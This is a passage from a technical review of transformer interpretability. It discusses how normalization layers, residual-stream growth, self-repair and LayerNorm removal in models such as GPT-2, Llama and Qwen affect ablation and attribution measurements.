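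Khemais measured this interaction in 39 ablation setups on small transformers trained for an artificial recall task. A model with non-interacting components predicted the ablated network's behaviour less accurately when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). A threshold seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 setups, but it failed on the other 25. The measurement also doesn't isolate normalization, because the MLP responds to the missing direction as well as to the changed scale.

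### A stream that lengthens with depth

Interpretability researchers reported in 2023 that in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the norm of the residual stream grows by a factor of about 1.045 per layer between layers 5 and 41, becoming almost five times as large. The first token is an exception because its norm grows very fast in the early layers. In most of the other models they examined, the norm also grew exponentially over long stretches of layers, although in some it shrank.

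Researchers later found similar growth in newer models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Vu and Nguyen) and Llama 3.1 70B (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*). Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models and tracked the stream's variance, which is roughly proportional to its squared length. In the pre-norm model, the variance grew about linearly with depth before training and exponentially after training.

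The residual stream would grow somewhat even if every layer wrote vectors of the same length. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) notes that *L* independent vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length about √*L*, so a later layer has to write a vector of about that length to have a comparable influence. This would lengthen the stream by a factor of about 2.9 between layers 5 and 41, well short of the observed factor. In GPT-2 XL, later layers also write longer vectors. The researchers who described this growth suggested that a model can't easily delete old information from a stream it reads only after normalization, but can easily outweigh it with larger new writes.

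The effect of a write of fixed length depends on its path to the output. Suppose the stream has length 100 at an early layer and 490 at a late one, and a component at each layer writes a perpendicular vector of length 20. The early write turns the stream by about 11 degrees and the late one by about 2 degrees. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) concludes that a pre-norm layer can write a nonzero update that has little functional effect.

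The final normalization, however, divides both writes by the same number, so their frozen-scale direct effects are equal if they point in equally useful directions. The early write has an advantage only through the layers soon after it, which divide the stream by a smaller scale and so receive the write at a larger size. The growth of the stream therefore raises the gain of early components along indirect paths but not along the direct path. It also complicates comparisons between layers, because a write's direct effect depends on its absolute length, while the size at which the next layer receives it depends on its length relative to the current stream.

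Models differ in whether late components make up for this by writing more strongly. In GPT-2 XL, attention and MLP outputs grow roughly in proportion to the stream over much of the model's depth. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the size of each layer's output, as a fraction of the stream's length, stayed fairly steady in the first half, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that the stream's variance grew substantially with depth, while the variance of the attention and MLP outputs grew only moderately.

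Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B one at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers wrote, but second-half layers were about as important for the model's predictions as earlier ones. We would expect this if late components act mainly through the direct path. The growth of the stream may be part of the reason. Late layers also have fewer layers after them, and may write in directions that those subsequent layers don't use.

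In *SiameseNorm*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) also found near-exponential growth in a pre-norm model with 1.3 billion parameters. They argue that deep layers must learn ever larger outputs to keep the same relative influence, and that many fail. Normalizing the initial token encodings raised their length from about 2 to 45 and flattened the growth in early layers, but the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) got worse by 0.4.

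### Very large coordinates

A single large coordinate can also set the scale. Suppose a stream has 4,096 coordinates, each equal to 1, so its scale is 1. Raising one coordinate to 1,000 raises the scale to about 15.7. Normalization then reduces the other 4,095 coordinates to about 0.064 each, even though they are still 1 in the stream.

Real models contain coordinates of this size. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang et al., 2026) reports two coordinates above 1,000 at the first token in Qwen3-235B-A22B. One of them was also unusually large at most other tokens. The paper calls a coordinate that stays large across most tokens a residual sink, and reports one in each of the four open models examined. In Qwen3-Next no value exceeded 38.5, but one coordinate was still consistently larger than the others.

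The learned weights largely suppress the large coordinate itself. In one model that Qiu and colleagues trained, most normalization weights were close to 1, while the weight on the large coordinate was as low as 0.004. Let *f* be that coordinate's size as a fraction of the stream's length, and let κ be its weight as a fraction of the largest weight. They proved that the root mean square of the normalized output is at most

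$$\gamma_{\max}\sqrt{1-f^2+\kappa^2 f^2}$$

When *f* is 0.99 and κ is 0.004, the limit is about 14% of the largest weight. The large coordinate therefore shrinks the whole output while contributing almost nothing to it directly.

When Qiu and colleagues capped the residual stream's values at 100 or less in a standard 2-billion-parameter model, training diverged, and a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss slightly. When they replaced RMSNorm with a function that treats each coordinate separately, the largest value fell from about 6,000 to 73, but the loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216. These results support their view that the model uses the large values to control its scale, although changing the normalization also changes training in other ways.

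Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, tested the coordinate's effect in a trained video-generation model. They changed it at selected tokens and measured the outputs of the next block's attention and MLP layers at those tokens. Setting it to zero raised these outputs to between 1.3 and 1.5 times their normal size, while setting it to 2.5 times its normal maximum reduced them to about half. At unaltered tokens, attention outputs changed by about 10% and MLP outputs hardly at all, as expected if the effect reaches other tokens mainly through attention. The same arithmetic applies to pre-norm language models, but the size of their responses could differ.

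In the example with 4,096 coordinates, removing a component that supplies 100 of the 1,000 units in the large coordinate raises all the other normalized coordinates by about 11%. Removing a component that writes a vector of length 20 perpendicular to the rest changes them by only about 0.02%. Freezing the scale therefore causes little error for most components in such a stream, but it can cause a large error for those that write to the large coordinate.

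*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) traces the extreme values at the first token of Qwen3-4B to the MLP in layer 7. These values then stay almost unchanged in the residual stream through the later layers. Ablating that MLP at the first token should therefore rescale everything later components receive from that token.

### Where the model normalizes

The position of the normalization determines which components share a scale. In the formulas below, *F* is an attention or MLP layer.

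| Placement | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before each layer (pre-norm) | $x+F(\text{Norm}(x))$ | GPT-2, Llama 3.1 |
| After the residual sum (post-norm) | $\text{Norm}(x+F(x))$ | The original transformer |
| On each layer's output | $x+\text{Norm}(F(x))$ | OLMo 2 |
| On both input and output | $x+\text{Norm}(F(\text{Norm}(x)))$ | Gemma 2 |

In a pre-norm transformer, an ablation leaves unchanged the vectors that other components have already written to the residual stream. But it rescales the copies that later layers receive at the same token, and the entire final stream before the unembedding. Normalization divides each write only once along the direct path to the unembedding.

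In a **post-norm** transformer, normalization divides the residual stream itself, so ablating a component rescales everything already in the stream at that token, including the token's original encoding. The following layers then add their outputs to this rescaled stream. Each later normalization also divides an early write again. If each layer adds a perpendicular vector as long as the stream, every normalization shrinks the existing contents by a factor of √2, and after ten of them an early write is 32 times smaller. Post-norm keeps the stream at a roughly constant length, but Li and colleagues point out that the gradient along the main path then contains a normalization Jacobian for every layer, and that the product of these Jacobians can vanish or explode.

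SiameseNorm keeps two streams. Each component adds its output to both, but the model normalizes only one of them after each addition. Ablating a component therefore has two direct effects of different scales, one through each stream.

The model adds up the outputs of all the heads in an attention layer and then normalizes the sum, so ablating one head rescales what the other heads in that layer write. If a layer had only two heads, writing perpendicular vectors of equal length, removing one would make the other's contribution about 1.4 times as large. With 32 such heads, removing one enlarges the others' contributions by less than 2%. Multiplying the sum by a constant has no effect, because the normalization cancels it.

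*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) shows that direct attribution can be wrong when it ignores output normalization. In OLMo models, adding up the heads' contributions without this normalization gave 3.05 times the correct total. Multiplying each contribution by the normalization's weights and dividing by its scale brought the ratio to 0.9999. Llama 3.1, a pre-norm model, didn't need this correction. The correction uses the scale from the unmodified run, so it correctly splits the layer's output among the heads but doesn't predict how ablating one head changes the others' contributions.

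In pre-norm models and Gemma 2, an ablation rescales the other components' outputs as they enter the next layer. This doesn't happen in OLMo 2, because its layers receive the stream unnormalized, as the formulas in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) show. In all of these models, the ablation can still change the final scale. Kim and colleagues found that the stream grew more slowly when the model normalized both inputs and outputs. If each layer adds about the same variance, the total variance grows linearly with depth, so the stream's length grows with the square root of depth.

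**Queries and keys.** A model can also normalize the vectors that an attention head compares when it decides where to attend. OLMo 2 does this in addition to normalizing its outputs, while Gemma 2 does not, as *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) notes. *IMU-1* (2026) gives the attention weights as

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{Q}{\text{RMS}(Q)}\cdot\frac{K^\top}{\text{RMS}(K)}\right)$$

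where *Q* and *K* hold the queries and keys, and γ is a learned number. Removing one component's contribution to a query rescales the other components' contributions to that query. This can change where the head attends, but it doesn't directly rescale the values that the head copies.

In a pre-norm model without biases, query and key normalization also cancels the scale of the preceding normalization, because that scale multiplies each query or key by a single number, which the second normalization divides out. An ablation that changes only the scale at a token therefore leaves that token's queries and keys unchanged, but changes the size of the values that heads copy from it. Cheng and colleagues make a similar distinction for their video models, in which changes of scale act mainly through the values and the MLP.

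## Ablation studies in which later layers offset the loss

Downstream gain can also be below one. Suppose a component adds 10 units to the logit difference, and a later component always writes −0.4 times what it reads from the first. In the clean run, the two together contribute 10 − 4 = 6 units. Ablating the first removes both its 10 units and the second's −4, so the logit difference falls by 6, not 10. The later component applies the same factor of −0.4 in both runs, giving a gain of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the network appears to offset 4 units of the loss even though nothing in it has adapted.

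Researchers call this kind of shortfall self-repair because later components change in a way that offsets part of the loss. Despite the name, the shortfall can arise without any reaction to damage.

### Measuring self-repair

Researchers first noticed self-repair in the name task, and then in a set of factual prompts after ablating whole layers. Rushing and Nanda tested it much more broadly by ablating attention heads one at a time on ordinary text. They used a million tokens from the Pile, a large training dataset, for the Pythia models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and fewer for other models such as Llama-7B. The main measurements used resample ablation, with activations from unrelated text. They defined

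$$\text{self-repair} \;=\; \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect, measured with a frozen scale. For example, suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablation removes all of it but lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the opening example it is −6 − (−10) = 4, so the formula counts fixed opposition as self-repair.

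Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in models of several sizes and families. The self-repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still lowered the logit somewhat.

Two heads in Pythia-410M showed clear self-repair on average, but on individual tokens the amount ranged from far less than the direct effect to far more. When self-repair exceeded the direct effect, the model predicted the right token better without the head. A third head had large direct effects that had no clear relation to the change in the logit after ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

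### Normalization, neurons and suppression heads

Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms of self-repair, the first being the final normalization. In the Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after a head in the last layer. Ablating such heads still produced self-repair. Ablating one of them, in Pythia-160M, lowered the normalization scale and so enlarged the other components' contributions. This happened on 91% of the head's top tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation, and 100% with zero ablation.

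To estimate this effect, they subtracted the changes in the direct effects of later heads and MLPs from the total self-repair and attributed the remainder to the scale. This remainder averaged about 30% of the ablated head's direct effect across many layers. They consider the figure a rough indication. The shares on single tokens were often extreme, so they capped each one between 0 and 100% before averaging, which set negative shares to zero. They also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair itself, which is a smaller amount whenever repair is incomplete. Replaying an ablation with the scale frozen measures the effect more directly.

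The second mechanism involved small sets of neurons in the final MLP layer. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that self-repaired most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of that head's top tokens. In Pythia-160M, the corresponding neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the clean run and lowered it less after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and they illustrate it with a later component that writes −0.7 times an earlier one's contribution. Their study therefore already included fixed opposition as a source of self-repair. However, these neurons changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, none was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

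Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided self-repair in the name task into parts that add up to the total. They ablated heads that copy the right name to the last position and tracked the copy-suppression heads separately. These later heads attend to the name that the model is about to predict and lower its logit. With the top ten copying heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the repair came to 0.97 logits:

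| Source of repair | Logits |
|---|---|
| Weaker copy suppression | 0.32 |
| Net change in all other heads and MLPs | 0.51 |
| Final normalization | about 0.14 |

The suppression heads subtracted 0.41 logits in the clean run, and the ablation removed more than three-quarters of that suppression.

The amount of repair also depended strongly on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models using ablations that each removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. In the 410-million-parameter model, repair offset the whole loss and left the logit difference slightly higher than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the logit difference still fell by 0.38. One reason is that clean-run suppression was about 1.1 logits in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger, so the larger model had less suppression to release. The same loss of direct contribution can therefore produce a measured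 effect near zero in one model and a substantial effect in another.

The 0.51 logits from other components are harder to interpret because the total doesn't distinguish weaker negative contributions from new positive ones. A head whose contribution changes from −0.2 to −0.1 adds 0.1, and so does one whose contribution changes from 0 to 0.1.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation, a gain already present in the clean run. They varied the component's signal in steps, whereas an ordinary ablation compares only two states, with and without the signal.

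Their method uses pairs of prompts with opposite answers. Let *a* be a component's activation on one prompt and *a′* its activation on the partner. The midpoint is *m* = (*a* + *a′*)/2 and the contrast is Δ = *a′* − *a*. The experimenter sets the activation to

$$a(\lambda) \;=\; m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

where λ is the dose. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, and −1 replaces it with the partner's. At 0 the component is at the midpoint, where it keeps what the two prompts share but no longer favours either answer.

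An ordinary ablation, which replaces the activation with a fixed value *v*, also has a dose on this scale, equal to 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so that *m* = 3 and Δ = −4. Replacing the 5 with 3 gives a dose of 0, replacing it with the false statement's 1 gives −1, and zero ablation gives −1.5. Zero ablation therefore removes the signal for "true" and also pushes the model further towards "false" than the false statement itself would.

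Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference prompts are balanced between the two answers. But the dose can be large for a pair with little contrast, and the study found magnitudes as high as 5.1. Resample ablation from a balanced set of similar prompts gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on which answer the randomly chosen prompt has. The three methods therefore give the same component different doses, and the dose varies from prompt to prompt.

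#### The experiment

Ahmad and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs, a known fact and a version with one attribute changed. They analyzed only the pairs that the model judged correctly, between 478 and 598 per model. They measured the output as the average logit of words for the right verdict minus the average logit of words for the wrong one.

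In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the verdict. The researchers then examined 81 directions in later components, most of them single neurons, whose output vectors raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "false" and "wrong". They chose these directions from the weights alone, before running any intervention.

At each dose of the core, the researchers replaced a later direction's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where the core had received the same dose. The direction's contribution *E* is the resulting fall in the output measure. *E* is positive if the direction supports the right verdict and negative if the direction opposes it.

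A component that switches on only when the core fails would have a flat contribution at first and a rising one below some dose. A component that always responds in proportion to the core's signal would give a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) \;=\; \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The slope γ is the fixed influence of the core's signal on the direction's contribution, and the intercept is the contribution that remains at dose 0. The study calls a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

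The researchers fitted the lines at doses +1, 0 and −1. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The lines predicted the contributions at +½ and −½, which the fits had not used, and explained 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Slightly curved functions predicted these points better, so the straight line is an approximation. It also fails beyond a dose of −1, where the responses level off.

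One neuron in the last layer of the Qwen model acts as a counterweight to the core. Its fitted intercept is −1.79 and its slope is −1.16, so it contributes about −2.95 in the clean run (dose 1) and about −1.79 at dose 0. An ablation that removed the core's signal would count the difference of 1.16 as self-repair, although the neuron opposes the right verdict in both cases. It supports the right verdict only past a dose of −1, when the core pushes strongly towards the wrong one.

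#### Further tests

Several other results suggest that these couplings exist before any ablation. Directions tended to have steeper slopes when the core's output vector aligned more closely with the weights through which they read the stream (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models). However, this alignment doesn't predict whether a slope is positive or negative, and it correlates about as strongly with the clean-run contribution as with slope size. In the base models, before instruction tuning, the same components responded in the same way.

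Changes in the final normalization scale explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three directions that the study checked in detail. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of about 30%, because deleting an activation usually shrinks the residual stream, while swapping in a partner's activation need not. Ahmad and colleagues still recommend freezing the scale for deletions.

They also repeated the experiment on the known circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small, whose core is a pair of heads that copy the right name to the last position. Seven of the ten later heads that the intervention could reach responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Five of the seven were heads that researchers had labelled backups because they seemed to take over after an ablation. A copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, −0.89, seven times the next steepest.

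One of the remaining heads had a curved response, which might have looked like a switch, because the copy-suppression head lay between it and the core. When the researchers set the copy-suppression head to its partner value along with the core, the curve became nearly straight.

#### How this changes the older reading

When a head contributes more after an ablation, the older interpretation is that it has taken over a lost function. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* instead attributes the increase to the removal of the core's signal, which had been suppressing that head's contribution. On this interpretation, the effect size of 6 in the opening example correctly measures what the network loses, with no compensating reaction to correct for, though it still understates what the component itself wrote.

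The dose scale may also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, because two tokens with equal direct effects can receive different doses. Ahmad and colleagues did not test this on general text, where most prompts have no natural partner with the opposite answer.

A direction can have a negative slope without opposing the verdict in the clean run. One Mistral neuron has an intercept of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so its fitted contribution is almost zero in the clean run and 0.095 at dose 0. With measurements at only those two points, it would look like a dormant backup that the ablation had activated. In the linear fit, however, the neuron has two influences that nearly cancel in the clean run, and the ablation removes one of them.

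### Adjacent layers that oppose each other

Later layers also offset earlier ones without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that each pair of layers adds to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers tended to add vectors in opposing directions, with an average cosine similarity near −0.2. Layers further apart mostly added perpendicular or similar vectors. If two adjacent layers add vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second vector cancels a fifth of the first.

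The opposition between adjacent layers was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model. It developed during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through and had begun to appear by 21%. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show it. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in GPT-2 as well, so this opposition can't be the general cause of self-repair.

#### Scaling the previous layer

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the one before it, since a negative cosine between their outputs could also arise if both depended on something earlier. They multiplied the previous layer's contribution to the next layer's input by 1 + α, with α ranging from −1, which removes the contribution, to 1, which doubles it. They then measured the cosine between the original contribution and the next layer's output. The cosine became more negative almost linearly as α increased, which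 showed that the next layer was responding to the previous one. When they amplified the contribution much further, the correction weakened.

Removing the contribution altogether made the cosine positive in some layers, especially early ones, meaning that the next layer wrote in the direction of the missing vector. A layer that only subtracted a fixed fraction of its predecessor's output would have given a cosine of about zero. The positive value could come from active compensation, or from a fixed response with a positive intercept, like that of the Mistral neuron.

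#### Which directions the next layer corrects

The average of −0.2 could mean that the next layer shrinks everything a little or that it removes some directions and keeps others. Patrawala and colleagues separated these cases with the Jacobian *J* of the next layer's contribution. They took the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, (*J* + *J*ᵀ)/2. For a small change along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, the amount left along that direction after the layer is

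$$1 + \mu$$

times the original. An eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer cancels the change completely, 0 that it leaves it alone, and +0.5 that it enlarges it by half. The later component in the opening example corresponds to −0.4.

Patrawala and colleagues examined the 50 directions that made up the largest part of the previous layer's contribution. Where adjacent layers opposed each other, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and +0.5, meaning that the next layer removed some directions almost entirely and strengthened others. Elsewhere, the eigenvalues clustered around 0. They suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones after gathering more context, but they did not test this directly.

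These eigenvalues describe the residual stream just after one layer, not the final output. A layer can cancel a vector and still write information from it in another direction, so the original change can still affect the prediction even when the eigenvalue is −1.

#### Normalization as a possible cause

Patrawala and colleagues also considered whether normalization could cause later layers to oppose earlier ones. Normalization removes the residual stream's length from the input to a pre-norm layer, so the layer cannot scale its output to match the stream. Training might therefore favour layers that write too much and later layers that remove the excess.

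They compared models that normalize in different places. The opposition was more pronounced in Gemma 2 than in Gemma 1, which does not normalize its layers' outputs, and it remained strong in OLMo 2, which normalizes only outputs. Cutting back an excess should also shrink the previous contribution evenly, but the eigenvalues showed selective removal. They concluded that normalization alone does not explain the pattern. The models differ in more than normalization, so the comparison does not rule out a partial role for it.

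### What ablation can and cannot distinguish

Three small networks show why the mechanism behind a loss can't be inferred from its size. In each, the first component contributes 10 units, and ablating it causes a loss of 6.

- *Fixed opposition*: a later component always writes −0.4 times what it reads.
- *Active compensation*: a later component writes nothing in the clean run and 4 after the ablation.
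- *Rescaling*: the other components contribute 20, and the ablation lowers the final normalization scale from 1 to 5/6, which raises their contribution to 24.

| | Fixed opposition | Active compensation | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in the clean run | 6 | 10 | 30 |
| Output after the ablation | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| Loss | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Loss with the scale frozen | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Loss with the later component frozen | 10 | 10 | – |
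| Further loss from ablating the later component too | 0 | 4 | – |

Freezing the scale identifies offsets caused by rescaling. Freezing the later component at its clean output confirms that its change offsets the loss, but the result is 10 in both the network with fixed opposition and the one with active compensation. Ablating the later component after the first one has been removed distinguishes these cases, because the later component then contributes to the output only in the network with active compensation.

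Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use this kind of second ablation to search for backups. They prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model, so measuring components individually in that model can miss a backup. In GPT-2 small, they found heads whose ablation effects grew once the main name-copying heads were ablated. Freezing these heads at their clean outputs sharply reduced the logit difference. Fixed opposition would also produce this drop, so the growth in the heads' ablation effects is better evidence that the output had come to depend on them.

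Even that growth can occur without a component changing how it works. Suppose a later component always writes 4 − 0.4*x*, where *x* is what it reads from the first. It writes nothing when *x* is 10 and 4 when *x* is 0, so it matches the active-compensation column in every row. Gong and colleagues can therefore be right that a head matters only after an ablation, and Ahmad and colleagues can also be right that its response to the core is fixed.

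Intermediate doses can distinguish this component from one that stays off until the signal is nearly gone. At *x* = 5, this component writes 2, while the other still writes nothing. The half-dose measurements suggest that most of the components Ahmad and colleagues tested respond steadily, but they do not rule out other components that switch on only after an ablation.

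## Experiments that freeze, remove or bypass normalization

Rescaling is the easiest of the three mechanisms in the table above to test, because a researcher can stop the scale from changing and repeat the measurement. The researcher can train a model until it no longer needs to compute scales, reuse the scales from an unmodified run during an ablation, or insert a change just after a normalization instead of before it.

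### Training GPT-2 to work without LayerNorm

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed every LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2, the largest of which has 1.5 billion parameters. LayerNorm is affine except for the division by σ, so they replaced σ with a constant:

$$\text{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}+\beta$$

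Here $\bar\sigma$ is the average of σ over many tokens at the moment of replacement, so each normalization has its own constant.

Replacing all the LayerNorms at once damaged the models beyond repair, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. They started with the LayerNorms on the MLP inputs, from the first layer to the last, then replaced those on the query and key inputs, those on the value inputs, and finally the one before the unembedding. In GPT-2 small, they made the first replacement at step 20 of 300 and the last at step 104, with about 524,000 tokens per step.

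A single constant works poorly if some tokens have much larger residual stream norms than others. The procedure therefore includes a second training loss that penalizes tokens whose final scale is far from the average. An earlier version without this loss worked for GPT-2 small but not for the larger models.

As a control, they fine-tuned each model for the same number of steps with its LayerNorms intact and without the second loss. The table gives the prediction loss on held-out text from OpenWebText.

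| Model | Original | Control | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

The models without LayerNorm did slightly better than the originals, but only because they had trained further on this kind of text. They did worse than the controls by between 0.01 and 0.07, and longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

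On the Pile, GPT-2 XL's average loss rose from 2.44 to 130. Three of the 10,000 samples caused nearly all of the increase. They contained tokens or token combinations that OpenWebText lacks, such as tabs in program code, and the loss on some tokens reached the millions. An ordinary final LayerNorm limits the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding, and therefore the size of the logits, but a constant divisor does not.

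This failure can be avoided. Kanavalau and colleagues faded out all of GPT-2 XL's LayerNorms together, using a gate that gradually replaced the computed scale with a fixed one, and got a loss of 2.65 on the Pile. A version that kept only the final LayerNorm reached 2.53, against 2.47 for Baroni and colleagues' control. The final LayerNorm is harder to remove than the others because, as Kanavalau and colleagues proved, a model without it can lower its loss just by lengthening the final residual stream vector once the right token has the highest logit. In small models they trained from scratch on children's stories, the logits grew rapidly unless a second loss held the final scale near a fixed target.

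Baroni and colleagues first concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The 2026 conference version, retitled *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, limits the claim to small transformers at inference. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, since every model in the study belongs to the GPT-2 family. Normalization may be harder to remove from newer models that control their scale with coordinates whose values are in the thousands.

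### The error in direct logit attribution

Baroni and colleagues then used GPT-2 small to measure how far direct logit attribution is from the true direct effect. For every attention head, they computed both quantities for the logit of the correct next token, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They defined the error as

$$\frac{\text{mean}\,|\text{DLA}-\text{DE}|}{\text{mean}\,|\text{DE}|}$$

where DLA is the direct logit attribution and DE is the direct effect. The error was 49% in the original model, 58% in the control and 0% in the model without LayerNorm. The first two figures have wide confidence intervals (30 to 66% and 39 to 75%), so the difference between them may be noise. The zero follows from the algebra of the final normalization, because the two quantities are identical when the scale can't change. The informative result is therefore the 49%.

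Removing one head usually changes the scale very little, but the error in direct logit attribution can still be large if the other components contribute far more to the logit than the head does. Suppose they contribute 20 and the head contributes 0.3. If removing the head lowers the scale by 0.5%, the other components' contribution rises to about 20.1, so the logit falls by only 0.2. Direct logit attribution gives 0.3, which is 50% too high.

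The error may be smaller for a logit difference. If a change in scale raises every token's logit by 0.1, the model's prediction and the logit difference stay the same, but the 0.1 still appears as error in the single-token measurement. The 49% figure therefore doesn't apply directly to the name task. Baroni and colleagues also found no consistent ratio between the two quantities from sample to sample, so multiplying direct logit attribution by a constant would not correct it.

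### Attribution patching without LayerNorm

Nanda suggested that normalization is a major source of error in attribution patching, because the gradient taken through a normalization misses changes along the residual stream's own direction. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts from the name task. They patched the whole residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 small, one position at a time, a setting in which attribution patching is known to be inaccurate.

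For each layer, they summed the absolute errors across positions and compared the control with the model without LayerNorm. A positive score meant that removing LayerNorm had made the estimates more accurate. The score averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so removal did not improve the estimates.

Baroni and colleagues concluded that the errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the transformer. The obvious candidates are the softmax in attention and the activation functions in the MLPs. This agrees with Kramár and colleagues, who traced failures to attention heads that already place nearly all their weight on one token. However, the test used only very large patches in one small model on one task. Normalization could still matter more for a component that writes mostly along the residual stream's direction.

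### The first token

In GPT-2 medium with LayerNorm, the length of the stream at the first token jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at attention layer 3, which is close to ten times its length at other tokens. Without LayerNorm, the length at the first token stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer. The second training loss encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without that loss.

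Because of this difference in length, LayerNorm makes a change at the first token reach the next layer several times smaller than the same change at another token. If the divisor is constant, the change arrives at the same size at every token.

Attention to the first token changed much less. In the original model, 55% of heads placed at least 30% of their attention on it, compared with 45% in the model without LayerNorm. An intervention on the first token can therefore still affect many heads.

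### Neurons that act through the final scale

Some neurons in the last MLP, called confidence neurons or entropy neurons, affect the output almost entirely by changing the scale of the final LayerNorm. Their output vectors are long but point mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps nearly to zero, so they do little to favour one token over another. However, they increase the norm of the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm divides everything by a larger number.

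For example, suppose "Mary" leads "John" by 3 logits when the scale is 4. If a confidence neuron raises the scale to 5, the lead shrinks to 2.4. With only these two candidates, the probability of "Mary" falls from 95% to 92%, an effect that direct logit attribution misses.

Baroni and colleagues looked for neurons with long output vectors and nearly equal effects on all logits, and found the same top three in all three versions of GPT-2 medium. They then ablated these neurons by replacing their activations with their averages. In the original model, ablating all three lowered the entropy of the predictions (how widely the model spreads its probability) by more than 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. The effects were smaller in the control and absent in the model without LayerNorm, where the neurons still produced similar vectors but the final divisor no longer depended on them.

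Fine-tuning alone had already weakened these neurons, so only the further drop from the control to the model without LayerNorm is evidence about normalization. GPT-2 XL was an exception, since ablating its top three neurons moved the original model's confidence in the opposite direction.

Models without LayerNorm were overconfident, as expected if the neurons that lower confidence no longer worked. In GPT-2 medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three of these neurons in the GPT-2 small control, its entropy matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, so the loss of these neurons doesn't fully explain the difference between the models.

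These differences limit how far the converted models can stand in for the originals, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution. Direct attribution is exact in a converted model, but it describes that model's heads. A head in the original GPT-2 works alongside confidence neurons and a first-token residual stream with a very large norm, and its contribution may have changed during fine-tuning. The control reveals some of these changes, but it both keeps LayerNorm and lacks the second training loss, so it can't separate the effect of removing LayerNorm from the effect of that loss.

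### Freezing scales while searching for backup heads

Freezing the scale leaves the weights unchanged, so it requires no retraining. Gong and colleagues used it to check their search for backup heads in GPT-2 small. Their method ranks heads by how much the effect of ablating each one grows after the three main name-copying heads are removed.

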